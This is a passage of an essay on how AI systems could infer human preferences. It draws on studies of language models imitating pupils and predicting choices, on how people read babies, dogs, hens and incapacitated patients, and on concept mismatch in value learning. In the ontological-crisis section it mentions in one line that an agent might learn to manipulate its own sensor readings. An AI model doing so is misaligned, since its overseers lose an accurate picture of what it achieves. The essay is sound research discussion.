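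Liu and colleagues also tested whether models could infer what people want from the choices they make. The models read descriptions of 47 choices between sets of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For example, someone who picks that sweet over a set of two others probably likes it more than someone who had no alternative. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking.

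The experiment had no independent measure of how much the choosers liked each sweet, so the 0.97 shows that GPT-4o agreed with human judges, not that it inferred the choosers' preferences accurately. The judges' inferences almost exactly matched those of a formula that assumes people choose rationally (a correlation of 0.98). People seem to overestimate how rational others are. If so, an AI that learns to interpret behaviour as people do will make the same mistake, and a test that uses human judges as the standard will count it as correct. This is another reason to be cautious about the café and doughnut experiments of Evans and colleagues, which used that standard.

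The models may still have predicted the gambles better than people would have. Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the same choices, and they cite earlier research in which people also expected others to be closer to neutral about risk than they were.

### How models answer for themselves

A model may predict people badly because it expects them to do what it would do. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) put classic psychology questions to several generations of older models and recorded the models' own answers. These answers indicate where a model would mispredict people by assuming they would answer as it does, although the study did not ask the models to imitate or predict people.

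Larger and newer models answered more like people on questions about preferences, such as whether to take a gamble or a certain payment. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of six questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the older Claude 2 to one. Larger and newer models were also more often correct on questions about beliefs that most people get wrong, such as how to update a probability. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two.

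So as these models improved, their answers became less like people's mainly on questions with a correct answer that people tend to miss. The correlation in *CogGym* did not settle these cases.

### Playing a ten-year-old

The clearest evidence of competence leakage comes from schools. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) used answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils, aged about 8 to 11, to questions on short texts. In the half of the data used for comparison, pupils answered 69% correctly on average. Balog and Bakken told six language models to answer as a typical pupil of 10 or 11 would, and added that the pupil might not always be right. The models scored between 96% and 98.5%, with GPT-5.4 at 97% and Gemini 3.7 Flash at 98.5%.

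The models also showed almost none of the variation between strong and weak readers. Random guessing got only 38% right, but its spread of scores was closer to that of the real pupils than any model's was, by the measure Balog and Bakken used.

Balog and Bakken conclude that greater capability makes the imitation worse, but only two of their comparisons are between models from the same developer. GPT-5.4 scored 1.6 percentage points higher than GPT-4o-mini, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 1.3 points higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The other two models came from different companies. All six models scored close to perfect, which left little room for a difference, and two pairs are too few to establish a trend. The experiment does show that these newer models were no better at acting like a child when told to.

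In a stricter set-up, Balog and Bakken had each model write down at most four facts from the text, then answer from those facts without seeing the text again. This brought the average score of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to within about three points of the pupils', but the model still got different questions wrong. The correlation between how hard each question was for the model and how hard it was for the pupils was 0.30. Random guessing had a higher correlation with the pupils, 0.41, presumably because questions with more possible answers are harder for both a guesser and a child. The correlation between two groups of real pupils was 0.90.

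An AI could accurately predict how often people make mistakes but still predict poorly when they will make them. Only the ability to predict when people make mistakes helps it judge whether a particular choice was one.

In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) found evidence against the claim that capability makes leakage worse. They studied simulated pupils that trainee and working teachers use for practice. Each pupil has a written profile that lists what the child knows and which misunderstandings the child should keep. The researchers recreated moments when a simulated pupil had shown more understanding than its profile allowed, and tested whether five OpenAI models would make the same mistake. The more capable models generally made it less often.

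GPT-5.3, the model behind the original pupils, broke character in 62% of the recreated subtraction cases when it saw only the teacher's last question, and in 70% to 90% when it also saw the earlier conversation. Extra reasoning didn't reliably help. It made GPT-5.5 break character slightly less often on isolated questions but slightly more often in conversations.

The cases behind these figures all came from conversations in which a simulated pupil had already failed, so the figures don't measure how often leakage happens in general, and they may put GPT-5.3 at a disadvantage. The two school experiments may still be compatible, because Xu and colleagues told the models exactly what the child misunderstood, whereas Balog and Bakken gave only an age and a school year. A more capable model may be better at following a detailed description of someone's limits but still be poor at working out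 those limits itself. Inferring preferences usually requires the model to work them out, because it isn't given a description of what the person misunderstands.

### Predicting the pupil instead

Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced role-play with prediction in *HACHIMI-II*. Their system writes a third-person description of a pupil from their earlier answers. For each new question, it predicts what the pupil can follow, how confident they will be, and whether and where they will go wrong, then writes an answer that fits those predictions.

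One question was about the average speed of a pupil who walks 300 metres at 10 metres a minute and returns at 15. The walk takes 30 minutes there and 20 minutes back, so the average is 600 ÷ 50, or 12 metres a minute. The child whose answer was being predicted had got 80% of earlier questions right, but only 43% of the word problems. The system predicted that this child would work out the travel times correctly but then average the two speeds, so it answered 12.5. The real child also got the question wrong. Three versions of role-play, using the same underlying model, all gave the correct answer, 12.

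The system needed information about how average speed works to predict this mistake. In role-play, the same information hinders the model because it has to produce answers as if it lacked that information.

Jiang and colleagues tested the system on three sets of real pupils and measured how often it matched the pupil in being right or wrong. The last column of the table shows how often making the same guess every time would match, calculated from the pupils' average scores.

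| Pupils | Correct answers by real pupils | Agreement, best role-play | Agreement, prediction | Agreement, same guess every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese third-graders, mathematics | 83% | 53% | 75% | 83% (always "right") |
| Users of the Eedi learning platform, mathematics | 57% | 52% | 61% | 57% (always "right") |
| Brazilian school leavers, science | 39% | 48% | 63% | 61% (always "wrong") |

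Prediction clearly beat role-play on all three tests. But it beat a constant guess by only a few points on two of them and did worse than that guess on the Chinese test, so most of its advantage over role-play came from getting the pupils' general level right. It also ranked pupils in roughly the right order from weak to strong, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.70, which a constant guess can't do.

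When told to play a pupil, the model scored too high on one test and too low on another. On the Brazilian exam, it got about 82% right when real pupils got 39%, which is competence leakage. On the Chinese test, it got about 50% right when real pupils got 83%. A model told to play a pupil seems to produce a generic pupil, who may be more or less able than the real class.

The system predicted particular mistakes better than the role-playing models did, but far from reliably. Jiang and colleagues looked at moments in real tutoring records when a pupil made an error. The role-playing models made no error in 82% to 93% of these moments. The prediction system reproduced the same kind of error, at the same stage of the solution, in 32% of cases in one set of conversations and 57% in the other. In the second set, however, only about a quarter of the errors it produced matched a real one.

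It's also uncertain how much the change from "act as this pupil" to "predict this pupil" achieved by itself, because the system had several extra stages that role-play lacked. When Jiang and colleagues removed the stage that predicts how the pupil will handle the question but kept the third-person description, the average score on the Brazilian exam rose from 38% back to 80%. Writing about the pupil as "she" instead of "I" wasn't enough, and the gain came mainly from working out what the pupil would probably find difficult before answering. All the comparisons used one model, Qwen3.5, so they don't show whether a stronger one would predict pupils better.

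### Recent models on games and surveys

Economic games allow a more direct comparison of stronger and weaker models. In a *public goods game*, each of four players gets 20 tokens a round and can put any number into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so each contribution benefits the group but leaves the contributor worse off. People typically give about half their tokens at first and less in later rounds.

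In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had six sizes of one model family, Qwen 2.5, play this game in place of people. The models ranged from half a billion to 32 billion parameters, and at every size contributions stayed level or rose over ten rounds. Using one family removes the differences between developers, so this is fairly good evidence that size alone didn't make the imitation accurate. But Qwen 2.5 is an old family by the standards of late 2026. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) gathers fifteen comparisons of models and people in such games, largely from the studies' abstracts. In one, models that reasoned better came closer to the theoretical solution of a bargaining game than to what people did.

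*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also tested prediction, using 20 models that included Claude Opus 5 from July 2026. In one task, models predicted a person's next move in a game from their earlier moves. In another, they predicted a person's answer to one item of a personality survey from their answers to all the others.

They also had models play a guessing game against records of human players. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If everyone reasoned perfectly and expected the others to do the same, they would all pick 0. People don't do this, so winning depends on judging how far others will take the reasoning. In an experiment that Teo describes, the human average was about 37, so the winning number would have been about 25, and models guessed around 18.

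The table compares models from the same developer on these tasks and on questions from an economics contest, which measure ability in the subject.

| Model | Economics contest, correct | Next move in a game, average error out of 100 | Missing survey answer, correct | Guessing game, sessions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 18.1 | 46% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 21.1 | 47% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 22.0 | 48% | 10% |
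| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 19.3 | 45% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95% | 17.7 | 49% | 16% |

OpenAI's newer models were much better than GPT-4.1 at economics and slightly better at the survey, but worse at both tasks that involved human players. This fits the worry about a capability gap, since a model that reasons further may predict that people will too. But Anthropic's newer model improved on its predecessor in all three tasks about people, so the pattern may have more to do with how a company trains its models than with capability. Some of the differences in the guessing game are also only a few points.

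Across all the tasks that scored predictions about individuals, Claude Opus 5 came first and Gemini 3.1 Pro second. This is some evidence that strong general models are now the best available predictors of particular people, but even the best model got more than half of the missing survey answers wrong.

Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human behaviour in psychology experiments, ranked 18th of the 20 models at predicting individuals but second at reproducing the full range of answers that a population gives. On average, its answers varied 93% as much as people's did, while Claude Opus 5's varied 53% as much. The general models tended to give everyone something close to the typical answer.

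Huang and colleagues tried to get both kinds of accuracy by fine-tuning two general models on about 650,000 records of games, surveys and research papers. The models' match with whole populations improved by 46% to 63%, but their predictions of individuals improved by only 4% to 12%. The extra data taught the models much more about how much people differ than about what a particular person would do. An AI needs the second kind of knowledge to work out what one guest wants from a bowl of chips.

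## Learning from how people read animals, infants and patients

Even the best current models often mispredict individual people. People are the more capable side in the same task when a parent wonders why a baby is crying or a vet decides whether a cat is in pain. Researchers have tested how accurately people judge in several of these cases. Unlike an AI, the person guessing usually has a body and brain much like those of whoever they are guessing about, so these cases also give some idea of how much that similarity helps.

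### Imagining and theorising

Philosophers and psychologists have two main accounts of how people understand one another. On the *simulation* account, which Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman developed starting in the 1980s, we imagine being in the other person's situation, let our own mind react, and assume they would react the same way. On the *theory* account, we reason from a general model of how people work, much as a mechanic reasons about an engine.

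A question that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked in 1982 shows the appeal of simulation. Two men share a ride to the airport and arrive half an hour after their flights were due to leave. One learns that his flight left on time. The other learns that his left late, just five minutes ago. Who is more upset? Almost everyone (96%) said the second man. Hardly anyone has learned a law about near misses, but anyone can imagine standing at that gate. (A defender of the theory account can reply that people know the law without being able to state it, and many researchers now think people use both methods.)

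In the terms of the earlier sections, a person who simulates someone else runs their own planner on the other person's circumstances. Someone who sees a child snatch a hand off a hot stove takes for granted that the child dislikes being burned. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't rule out the alternative, that the child loves being burned and is bad at achieving it. The observer rules it out without effort by assuming that the child's mind works like their own, and this assumption is right to the extent that the two minds are alike.

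Thomas Nagel's essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) describes a limit on understanding other creatures by imagining ourselves in their place. Bats find their way by shrieking and listening to the echoes. Nagel could imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day. But he was imagining only what it would be like for *him* to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. More facts about bats wouldn't obviously help, because he would still have to interpret them with a human imagination.

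Nagel's question is about experience, and preferences may be easier to infer. A biologist can use a theory of bats, or an experiment, to establish that a bat prefers one roost to another without knowing how either feels to the bat.

### Putting one's own knowledge aside

Simulation can also fail between similar minds, because the guesser has to keep their own tastes and knowledge out of the guess. In a 1997 experiment by Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik, an adult tasted raw broccoli with delight and crackers with disgust, then held out a hand and asked a child for some more. Most 14-month-olds gave her crackers, which they liked themselves, while 18-month-olds mostly gave her broccoli.

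Adults understand that someone else may like a food they dislike, such as broccoli, but they have trouble imagining not knowing something they know. In a 1990 Stanford dissertation, Elizabeth Newton had people tap out the rhythm of well-known songs. The tappers expected listeners to name about half of the songs, but listeners named only 3 out of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and couldn't imagine how the tapping sounded without it.

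*The Curse of Expertise* (1999) bears more directly on the capability gap. Pamela Hinds asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long beginners would need for a complicated task. The experts underestimated the time more than people with intermediate experience did, and techniques meant to correct the error helped them little. But the experts relied largely on their own sense of the task and had no large record of beginners' attempts to learn from. The chess model Maia-2 did learn from such a record, and it predicts weak players' moves well despite having a strong player's knowledge.

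### Babies

Even when babies signal distress directly, it is hard to tell from the signal what is wrong. Lockhart-Bouron and colleagues (2023) recorded 39,201 cries from 24 babies at home and sorted them by what the parents did that stopped the crying, such as feeding. Neither trained adult listeners nor machine learning could reliably identify from the sound whether a baby was hungry, uncomfortable or lonely, although the sound did reliably indicate which baby was crying. Parents presumably rely on other evidence, such as when the baby was last fed, and try things until one works.

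A theory is not always a safer guide than imagination. Until the 1980s, doctors often operated on newborns with little or no pain relief, partly because they believed that a newborn's nervous system was too immature to feel pain as an adult's does. In 1987, Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues compared premature babies who received the painkiller fentanyl during heart surgery with babies who had only the usual light anaesthetic and a muscle relaxant. The second group had much stronger stress reactions and more complications afterwards. Anyone who imagined being the baby would have asked for the painkiller. The doctors distrusted that intuition because of their theory, and the muscle relaxant kept the babies from moving in ways that might have shown they were in pain.

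### Misreading dogs

Dog owners have more evidence, often years of it, and they tend to be confident. Many say that their dog looks guilty when it has done something forbidden. In 2009, Alexandra Horowitz asked owners to tell their dogs not to eat a treat, and then to leave the room. Some dogs ate the treat and some didn't, but Horowitz sometimes misled the owners about whether their dog had eaten it. The dogs looked guilty when their owners scolded them, whether or not the dogs had eaten the treat.

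Julie Hecht, an animal behaviour researcher, ran a follow-up in which the owners didn't scold their dogs. She found no direct support for the idea that disobedient dogs greet their owners with a guilty look. Owners couldn't tell from the dog's behaviour alone whether it had eaten the food. Dogs do show the look, but owners are wrong about what causes it.

People make the same mistake with emotions other than guilt. ASU News' *Think you understand your dog?* (2025) reports experiments in which Holly Molinaro and Clive Wynne showed people films of a dog in pleasant and unpleasant situations. They edited the films so that the dog's reaction to one situation looked like his reaction to another. Viewers judged the dog's mood by the situation they saw. They thought he was unhappy when he seemed to be looking at a vacuum cleaner, but happy when the same behaviour seemed to be a response to his lead.

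Using context is sensible, since dogs usually do like walks. By Bayes' rule, viewers should take their starting odds from the situation and then adjust them in light of the dog's behaviour, but they hardly adjusted them. Because the films showed only one dog, the experiments are better evidence about people than about dogs. That limitation matters less here, since people are making the inferences.

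Familiarity seems to matter more than kinship in how well people read other animals, at least among mammals. In a review of earlier work, Molinaro and Wynne (2025) note that people recognise the emotions of dogs better than those of tree shrews, that adults do better than children, and that people from cultures where dogs aren't usually pets may find dogs harder to read. Tree shrews are probably more closely related to us than dogs are. This matters for AI because an AI can become familiar with people even though it isn't related to them.

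### Asking the hens

Animal scientists had a practical reason to stop relying on such guesses. In 1964, Ruth Harrison's book *Animal Machines* described how British farms kept laying hens in crowded wire cages. According to the poultry scientist Duncan, the public outcry led the government to set up a committee under Professor Rogers Brambell, which reported in 1965. Among other things, the committee recommended a heavier mesh for cage floors instead of fine hexagonal wire, because it thought the fine wire would be uncomfortable for the birds' feet.

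In 1973, Barry Hughes and A. J. Black gave hens a choice of floors, and the hens preferred the fine wire. Its smaller gaps may support the foot at more points, which wouldn't occur to someone imagining thin wire under a bare human foot. The committee's members were intelligent, meant well and took advice, but they still misjudged the floor, as a simple choice test showed.

In a *preference test*, an animal has access to two or more options for a fixed time, and the experimenter records where it goes or how long it stays. This lets the animal judge the options instead of the observer, but the results still need interpretation. *Do hens suffer in battery cages?* (Dawkins, 1977) reports that hens with continuous access to a battery cage and a larger indoor pen showed no preference between them. Dawkins suggests that the two may not have seemed different enough to the hens. Hens clearly preferred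 an outdoor run to a cage, but those used to cages did so only once the run was familiar. An observer who had watched only their first choices could have concluded that caged hens like cages.

Choices also vary with the animal's state. *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* describes another of Dawkins's results, in which hens chose a cage with litter on the floor and no food over a wire-floored cage with food. Hungry hens chose the cage with food. Both choices are genuine, so which cage a hen prefers depends on how hungry it is.

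A simple choice doesn't show how much the animal cares, either. A hen might choose litter over wire as casually as a person chooses a blue pen over a black one. Scientists therefore started to make the animal work for what it chose. It has to squeeze through a gap, peck a key many times or push a weighted door, and the experimenter makes the task harder until the animal gives up. Food is a useful yardstick because everyone agrees that a hungry animal wants it. If a hen will push as heavy a door for litter as it will for food after some hours without eating, the observer can judge how much it wants litter without guessing β, its reliability as a chooser.

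Two reasonable methods can give nearly opposite rankings of the same species' preferences. Dawkins (1981), in *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens*, found that to reach litter, hens would enter cages so small that they could hardly turn around, so they seemed to value litter more than space. Lagadic and Faure (1987), in *Preferences of domestic hens for cage size and floor types*, trained hens to work for what they wanted and concluded that litter had a low priority compared with a larger cage. Perhaps a hen will put up with a tiny cage for a while but wouldn't choose to live in one.

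Other difficulties are more mundane. *Broiler Chicks' Motivation for Different Wood Beddings and Amounts of Soiling* describes an experiment in which chicks pushed a door to reach different kinds of litter. Litter affects the air around it, so the chicks might have wanted better air rather than the litter itself. They were also tested in groups, and a chick may go through a door because the others did. Testing them alone would remove that problem, but earlier research found that isolated hens have more trouble learning to use the door.

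Even careful choice tests have two limits. First, an animal chooses for the next few minutes. A dog will lap up antifreeze because it tastes sweet, even though the antifreeze will destroy its kidneys. Second, an animal can choose only among the things on offer, so preferring fine wire to coarse wire doesn't mean it likes wire. A partial remedy is to look for a different kind of evidence. In a 2001 study by Georgia Mason and colleagues, farmed mink pushed heavy doors to reach a pool of water. When the researchers shut them out of it, the animals' stress hormones rose about as much as when they had no food. This makes it less likely that the mink were swimming out of idle curiosity.

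### Predicting what a patient would want

Unlike hens, which never had a view about battery farming, unconscious patients did have views about their own care, and somebody often has to work out what those views were. Most US states tell relatives to make the decision the patient would have made, a standard known as *substituted judgment*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that this decision ought to be followed. A newborn has never decided anything of the kind, so the factual question may have no answer.

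For adults, researchers test the relatives with imaginary cases. They might describe a stroke followed by months in a coma, ask someone who can still answer whether they would want doctors to restart their heart, and separately ask the relative to predict the answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) describe their systematic review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of people and 151 scenarios, in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* The relatives and other chosen proxies were right about 68% of the time. Proxies the patient had picked did no better than the next of kin, discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy, and several studies found that doctors did worse.

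Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule based on what most Americans want, using no information about the individual patient. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise would not. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the relatives in 78.4%, so knowing the patient gave relatives no measurable advantage. (Both figures are above 68% probably because these scenarios were easier.)

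Percentages can also overstate how well relatives infer a patient's wishes. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of people considered treatments for a stroke, and the proxies were right 76.5% of the time. In the first scenario, they were right 96% of the time about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5% of the patients wanted it, so answering "yes" for everyone would have been slightly more accurate. A statistic called *kappa* corrects for this by scoring perfect agreement as 1 and the agreement expected by chance as 0. Here it ranged from −0.02 to 0.18.

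Later research hasn't changed the picture much. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review, found agreement between 33% and 100%, with a median of 71%. In two of the studies it includes, both from the 1990s, proxies did better if they had discussed the patient's wishes or heard the patient discuss them, so the evidence on talking is mixed. *I Wish I Knew* reviews research in which conversation mainly made proxies less likely to say they didn't know. If conversation makes proxies surer without making them more accurate, it is arguably worse than no conversation.

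As with the crackers, part of the trouble seems to be that people's own preferences affect their judgments about someone else's. According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (October 2026) reported a study in which proxies' own values, and their assumptions about life with dementia, seemed to affect what they recommended.

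A small calculation shows when it pays to consult one's own wishes. In one national survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Suppose a relative predicts that the patient wants whatever the relative would want, and let r be the correlation between their wishes. The chance of being right is

0.75² + 0.25² + 2r · 0.75 · 0.25 = 0.625 + 0.375r

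If the relative's and the patient's wishes are unrelated, projection is right 62.5% of the time, worse than the 75% the relative would get by predicting "no" for everybody. Projection does better only if r is above one third. So two people can have the same kind of brain, speak the same language and live in the same home, and still not be alike enough on the particular question for projection to be the better method.

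### AI as the proxy

A program has now predicted patients' treatment preferences about as well as relatives do. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports on three models that predicted whether 1,811 older Swiss adults would want resuscitation if their hearts stopped. One used only demographic facts, one used what a medical record would probably contain, and one added information about the person's preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models did better than the participants' own partners. The models have no feelings about the patient and can't imagine being one, so their predictions rest entirely on theory, and a fairly crude one.

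Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, tested GPT-4o, a language model that is now old. Fifteen people told it what mattered to them, then decided in five scenarios whether they would want resuscitation. After each decision, they saw what the model would have chosen for them and the reasons it gave. They said they agreed with the model in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%).

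But in nine of those 65 cases, the AI had recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen. It matched people's own choices only 56 times, or in 75% of all cases. Answering "yes" in the two scenarios with the better prognosis and "no" in the other three would have matched 53. Most of the AI's matches could therefore reflect what people generally want rather than anything specific to these individuals.

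The nine changes of mind are harder to interpret. Sim and colleagues suggest that the AI's detailed reasoning prompted people to reflect. It may have pointed out something they had overlooked, or it may just have been persuasive. Nine of the fifteen changed at least one of their stated priorities during the session, so many were still working out what they wanted. The figures do establish that asking people whether they agree with an AI's guess gives a higher score than comparing the guess with what they had already decided.

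In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) want to go further and train a language model on an individual's own writings and records. They cite research in which models read long interviews with people and then predicted their survey answers. The models were about 85% as accurate as the people themselves were when they repeated the survey two weeks later. That is much better than relatives do at predicting patients' preferences, though the questions were very different.

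Marchegiani (2026) objects in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if a patient wrote what they wanted in their emails, someone can read the emails. If they didn't, the model will fill the gap with what similar people want and make it sound personal. I think the first point overlooks evidence that may be scattered across thousands of messages, none of which mentions a ventilator, but is still informative when combined. Presenting other people's preferences as the patient's is a real danger, though, particularly with a model that writes fluently in the patient's voice.

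It's also unclear what would count as a correct prediction. Earp and colleagues concede that nobody can confirm one with an unconscious patient. The illness may have changed a patient who recovers, so even their later verdict doesn't settle what they would have said before. The imaginary scenarios avoid this by asking people in advance, but most of those people have never been close to such a state. Like the caged hen on its first day with the grass, they lack the relevant experience.

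### What carries over to an AI

An AI is in a far better position than a scientist studying a hen, because people can say what they want, while a hen that dislikes both floors can't reject the whole choice. But the relatives' results suggest that speech has limits. Many of them had years of conversation to draw on, and general talk about values still leaves a lot open about a decision such as whether to use a ventilator. They mostly hadn't discussed the particular decision with the patient, and even those discussions didn't reliably help.

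Likeness carries over less well to an AI, which has never been hungry and didn't inherit our reactions to pain. When a language model plays the part of someone, it does something like simulation, but its planner may differ from theirs in ways nobody has mapped. Predicting them in the third person is closer to applying a theory, and this worked better in the experiments with school pupils. A model that solves a problem while pretending to be a child who can't is failing to set aside what it knows, much as Newton's tappers did.

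On the other hand, an AI has been trained on what huge numbers of people wrote about being hungry, ashamed or in pain. People trying to understand bats have nothing comparable written by bats. This training gives the AI a great deal of familiarity with us, and the comparison of dogs with tree shrews suggests that familiarity can make up for much of a lack of kinship, though the AI may still not share our concepts. The writing also includes our errors. Dog owners have described guilty dogs for generations, and a model that learned about dogs only from their owners would attribute guilt to Oliver as readily as they do.

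What people write about themselves would contain fewer such errors, but people are often wrong about why they acted, and they seldom write down what seems too obvious to mention. A model could miss an unstated preference, as the committee missed the hens' feet, because nothing in its own experience would bring it to mind.

Preference tests might then be the most useful method to borrow. They worked for hens even though nobody could say what it is like to be a hen. An AI could let people try an option, watch whether they go back to it after the novelty wears off, and see what they will give up for it. But the scientists could put a hen back in its old cage after the test. Conitzer's ants couldn't have temporarily tried out a galaxy full of laboratories, and many options only a superhuman AI could offer may be just as hard to sample.

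## Checking that the AI and the person share concepts

The committee that misjudged the hens' floors thought of wire as heavy or fine, but the hens may have cared about how many points supported each foot. An AI could make a similar mistake even with a perfect model of how someone chooses, because people want things as they understand them, and the AI may use different concepts.

### A stone that turned out to be two

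In 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that the name "jade" covers two different minerals, nephrite and jadeite. Suppose a collector who loves jade has never heard of this and can't tell the two apart. Any piece of jade is worth 10 to her, and any other green stone is worth 1. She asks an AI to buy for her. The AI classifies stones by mineral, so it has to decide how much each mineral is worth to her.

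| What she loves about jade | Value of nephrite | Value of jadeite |
|---|---|---|
| How it looks and feels | 10 | 10 |
| That carvers in ancient China used it (they used nephrite) | 10 | 1 |
| That it is rare (jadeite is rarer) | 1 | 10 |
| That it is a single substance unlike any other | 1 | 1 |

All four rows fit everything she has ever bought, because she never knew which mineral she was buying. Knowing more chemistry doesn't help the AI choose among them. It could explain the difference and ask her, which would work well for jade but not for a distinction she couldn't follow.

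*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes the same problem within a single agent. An agent's *ontology* is its model of what exists. An *ontological crisis* happens when the agent adopts a better model and its goal may no longer be well defined, because the goal refers to things in the old model. For example, an agent that learned classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, it has to work out what its goal now refers to.

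De Blanc's remedy is to look for a translation φ from new states to old ones that lets each model imitate the other's predictions as closely as possible. The agent then values a new state as much as the old state it translates to:

U_new(s) = U_old(φ(s))

In the test case, an agent's goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four squares, but it discovers that there are five. A computer search for the best translation between the two layouts matched the ends with the ends, so the goal was still the right-hand end. The new middle square corresponded about half to the old second square and half to the old third. If the goal had been the second square, standing on the middle one would have been worth about half as much as reaching the goal. That would be strange if the agent's owner had chosen the second square because it had a power socket.

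For the collector, this method would presumably translate both minerals back to "jade" and value each at 10. That's a sensible default, but the method uses only each model's predictions, so it would assign the same values for someone who cares only about ancient carvers. De Blanc calls it ad hoc and impractical for large models. Builders could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the world, not the readings, which an agent might learn to manipulate.

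### Wanting things nobody can see

Unlike de Blanc's agent, which has both models to compare, an AI that serves a person has no direct access to the model in that person's head. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI researcher John Wentworth argues that this makes it hard even to define what the AI should learn.

People mostly care about *latent variables*, things they infer rather than observe directly, such as whether a smile is sincere. They also care about what is actually true, not just their own estimate of it. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. A quiet genocide is under way in some of the worlds, but the person notices it only when a picture happens to include a news report about mass graves. The AI may conclude that the person wants mass killings kept out of the news.

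If an AI aims at what is really happening rather than at what the person notices, it has to work out which things in the world, if any, the person's concepts refer to. This is called the pointers problem. For example, a person might want ghosts to be happy. If there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to this wish. The AI can use the person's model of the world, which contains ghosts and predicts badly, or its own model, in which the wish has no meaning.

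Wentworth assumes a perfectly rational person, so human error doesn't cause the difficulty. Even this person's behaviour reveals nothing about how much they value the happiness of people their choices never affect. Asking them to rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures is also difficult, because their model may not include those actions. Someone from before modern science, for example, could hardly have ranked proposals for genetic engineering.

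Some concepts should be much easier to match. Wentworth expects that even an alien would notice that trees form a repeating pattern and that examining one tree helps predict others.

### The bakery behind the unlocked building

Alice wants coffee, and she'd much rather get it from a bakery than from a fast-food restaurant. The only way to the bakery is through a building that she wrongly assumes is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who knows the building is open, and assumes that Alice does too, will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

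In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues turned this story into three small mazes. Each had a pink goal, a yellow goal and some blue blocks. Some squares in the blocks were lighter blue "notches" that travellers could walk through. Some simulated travellers knew this, while others treated every block as solid.

The hardest case was a traveller who preferred pink but didn't know about the notches. This traveller reached the pink goal in the one maze where it was accessible without them, and settled for yellow in the other two. An observer that assumed everyone understood the notches concluded, with high confidence, that the traveller preferred yellow. A second observer inferred the traveller's wants and picture of the maze together:

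P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

Here ζ is the path the traveller took, R is the reward function and T̃ is what the traveller thinks each move will do. This observer got the answer right. A traveller who understood the notches would normally have gone to the same colour every time, so going to different colours is good evidence that the traveller likes pink and sees solid blocks.

Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much an AI can lose by ignoring the person's picture of the situation:

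loss ≤ γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · D

D measures the largest difference between what a move does and what the person thinks it does. If the discount γ is 0.9, rewards run from −1 to 1 and the person mistakes one open door for a wall, then D is 2 and the limit is 180. But the values of any two policies can differ by at most 20 in this setting, so this one mistake makes the guarantee uninformative.

When 100 people watched the same paths, 70% inferred the right preference in the hardest case and at least 98% did in the other three. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint observer's and at 0.76 with the other observer's. These correlations come from only four scenarios, and the instructions had warned people that some travellers might not notice the notches.

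The observer went wrong because it assumed that the person knew what it knew, as with the peanut in the guest's chips. Rane and colleagues give the example of people who don't apply for financial support because they've never heard of it. But the notches are arguably more a missing fact than a different concept, like the closed noodle shop in Evans and colleagues' experiments. Also, the joint observer succeeded because the researchers had given it both possible pictures of the maze. An AI can consider that the collector thinks in terms of "jade" only if it has or can form that concept.

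### The case for shared concepts

Capable minds might develop much the same concepts without being designed to. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* hypothesizes that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains nearly everything that matters far from the system, and that people's everyday concepts are such summaries. It also hypothesizes that many different kinds of mind will learn to use roughly the same concepts.

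Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one mind can be certain of translating a concept into another's terms. Suppose that two minds make the same predictions about a pair of observations but may explain them differently. A concept is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

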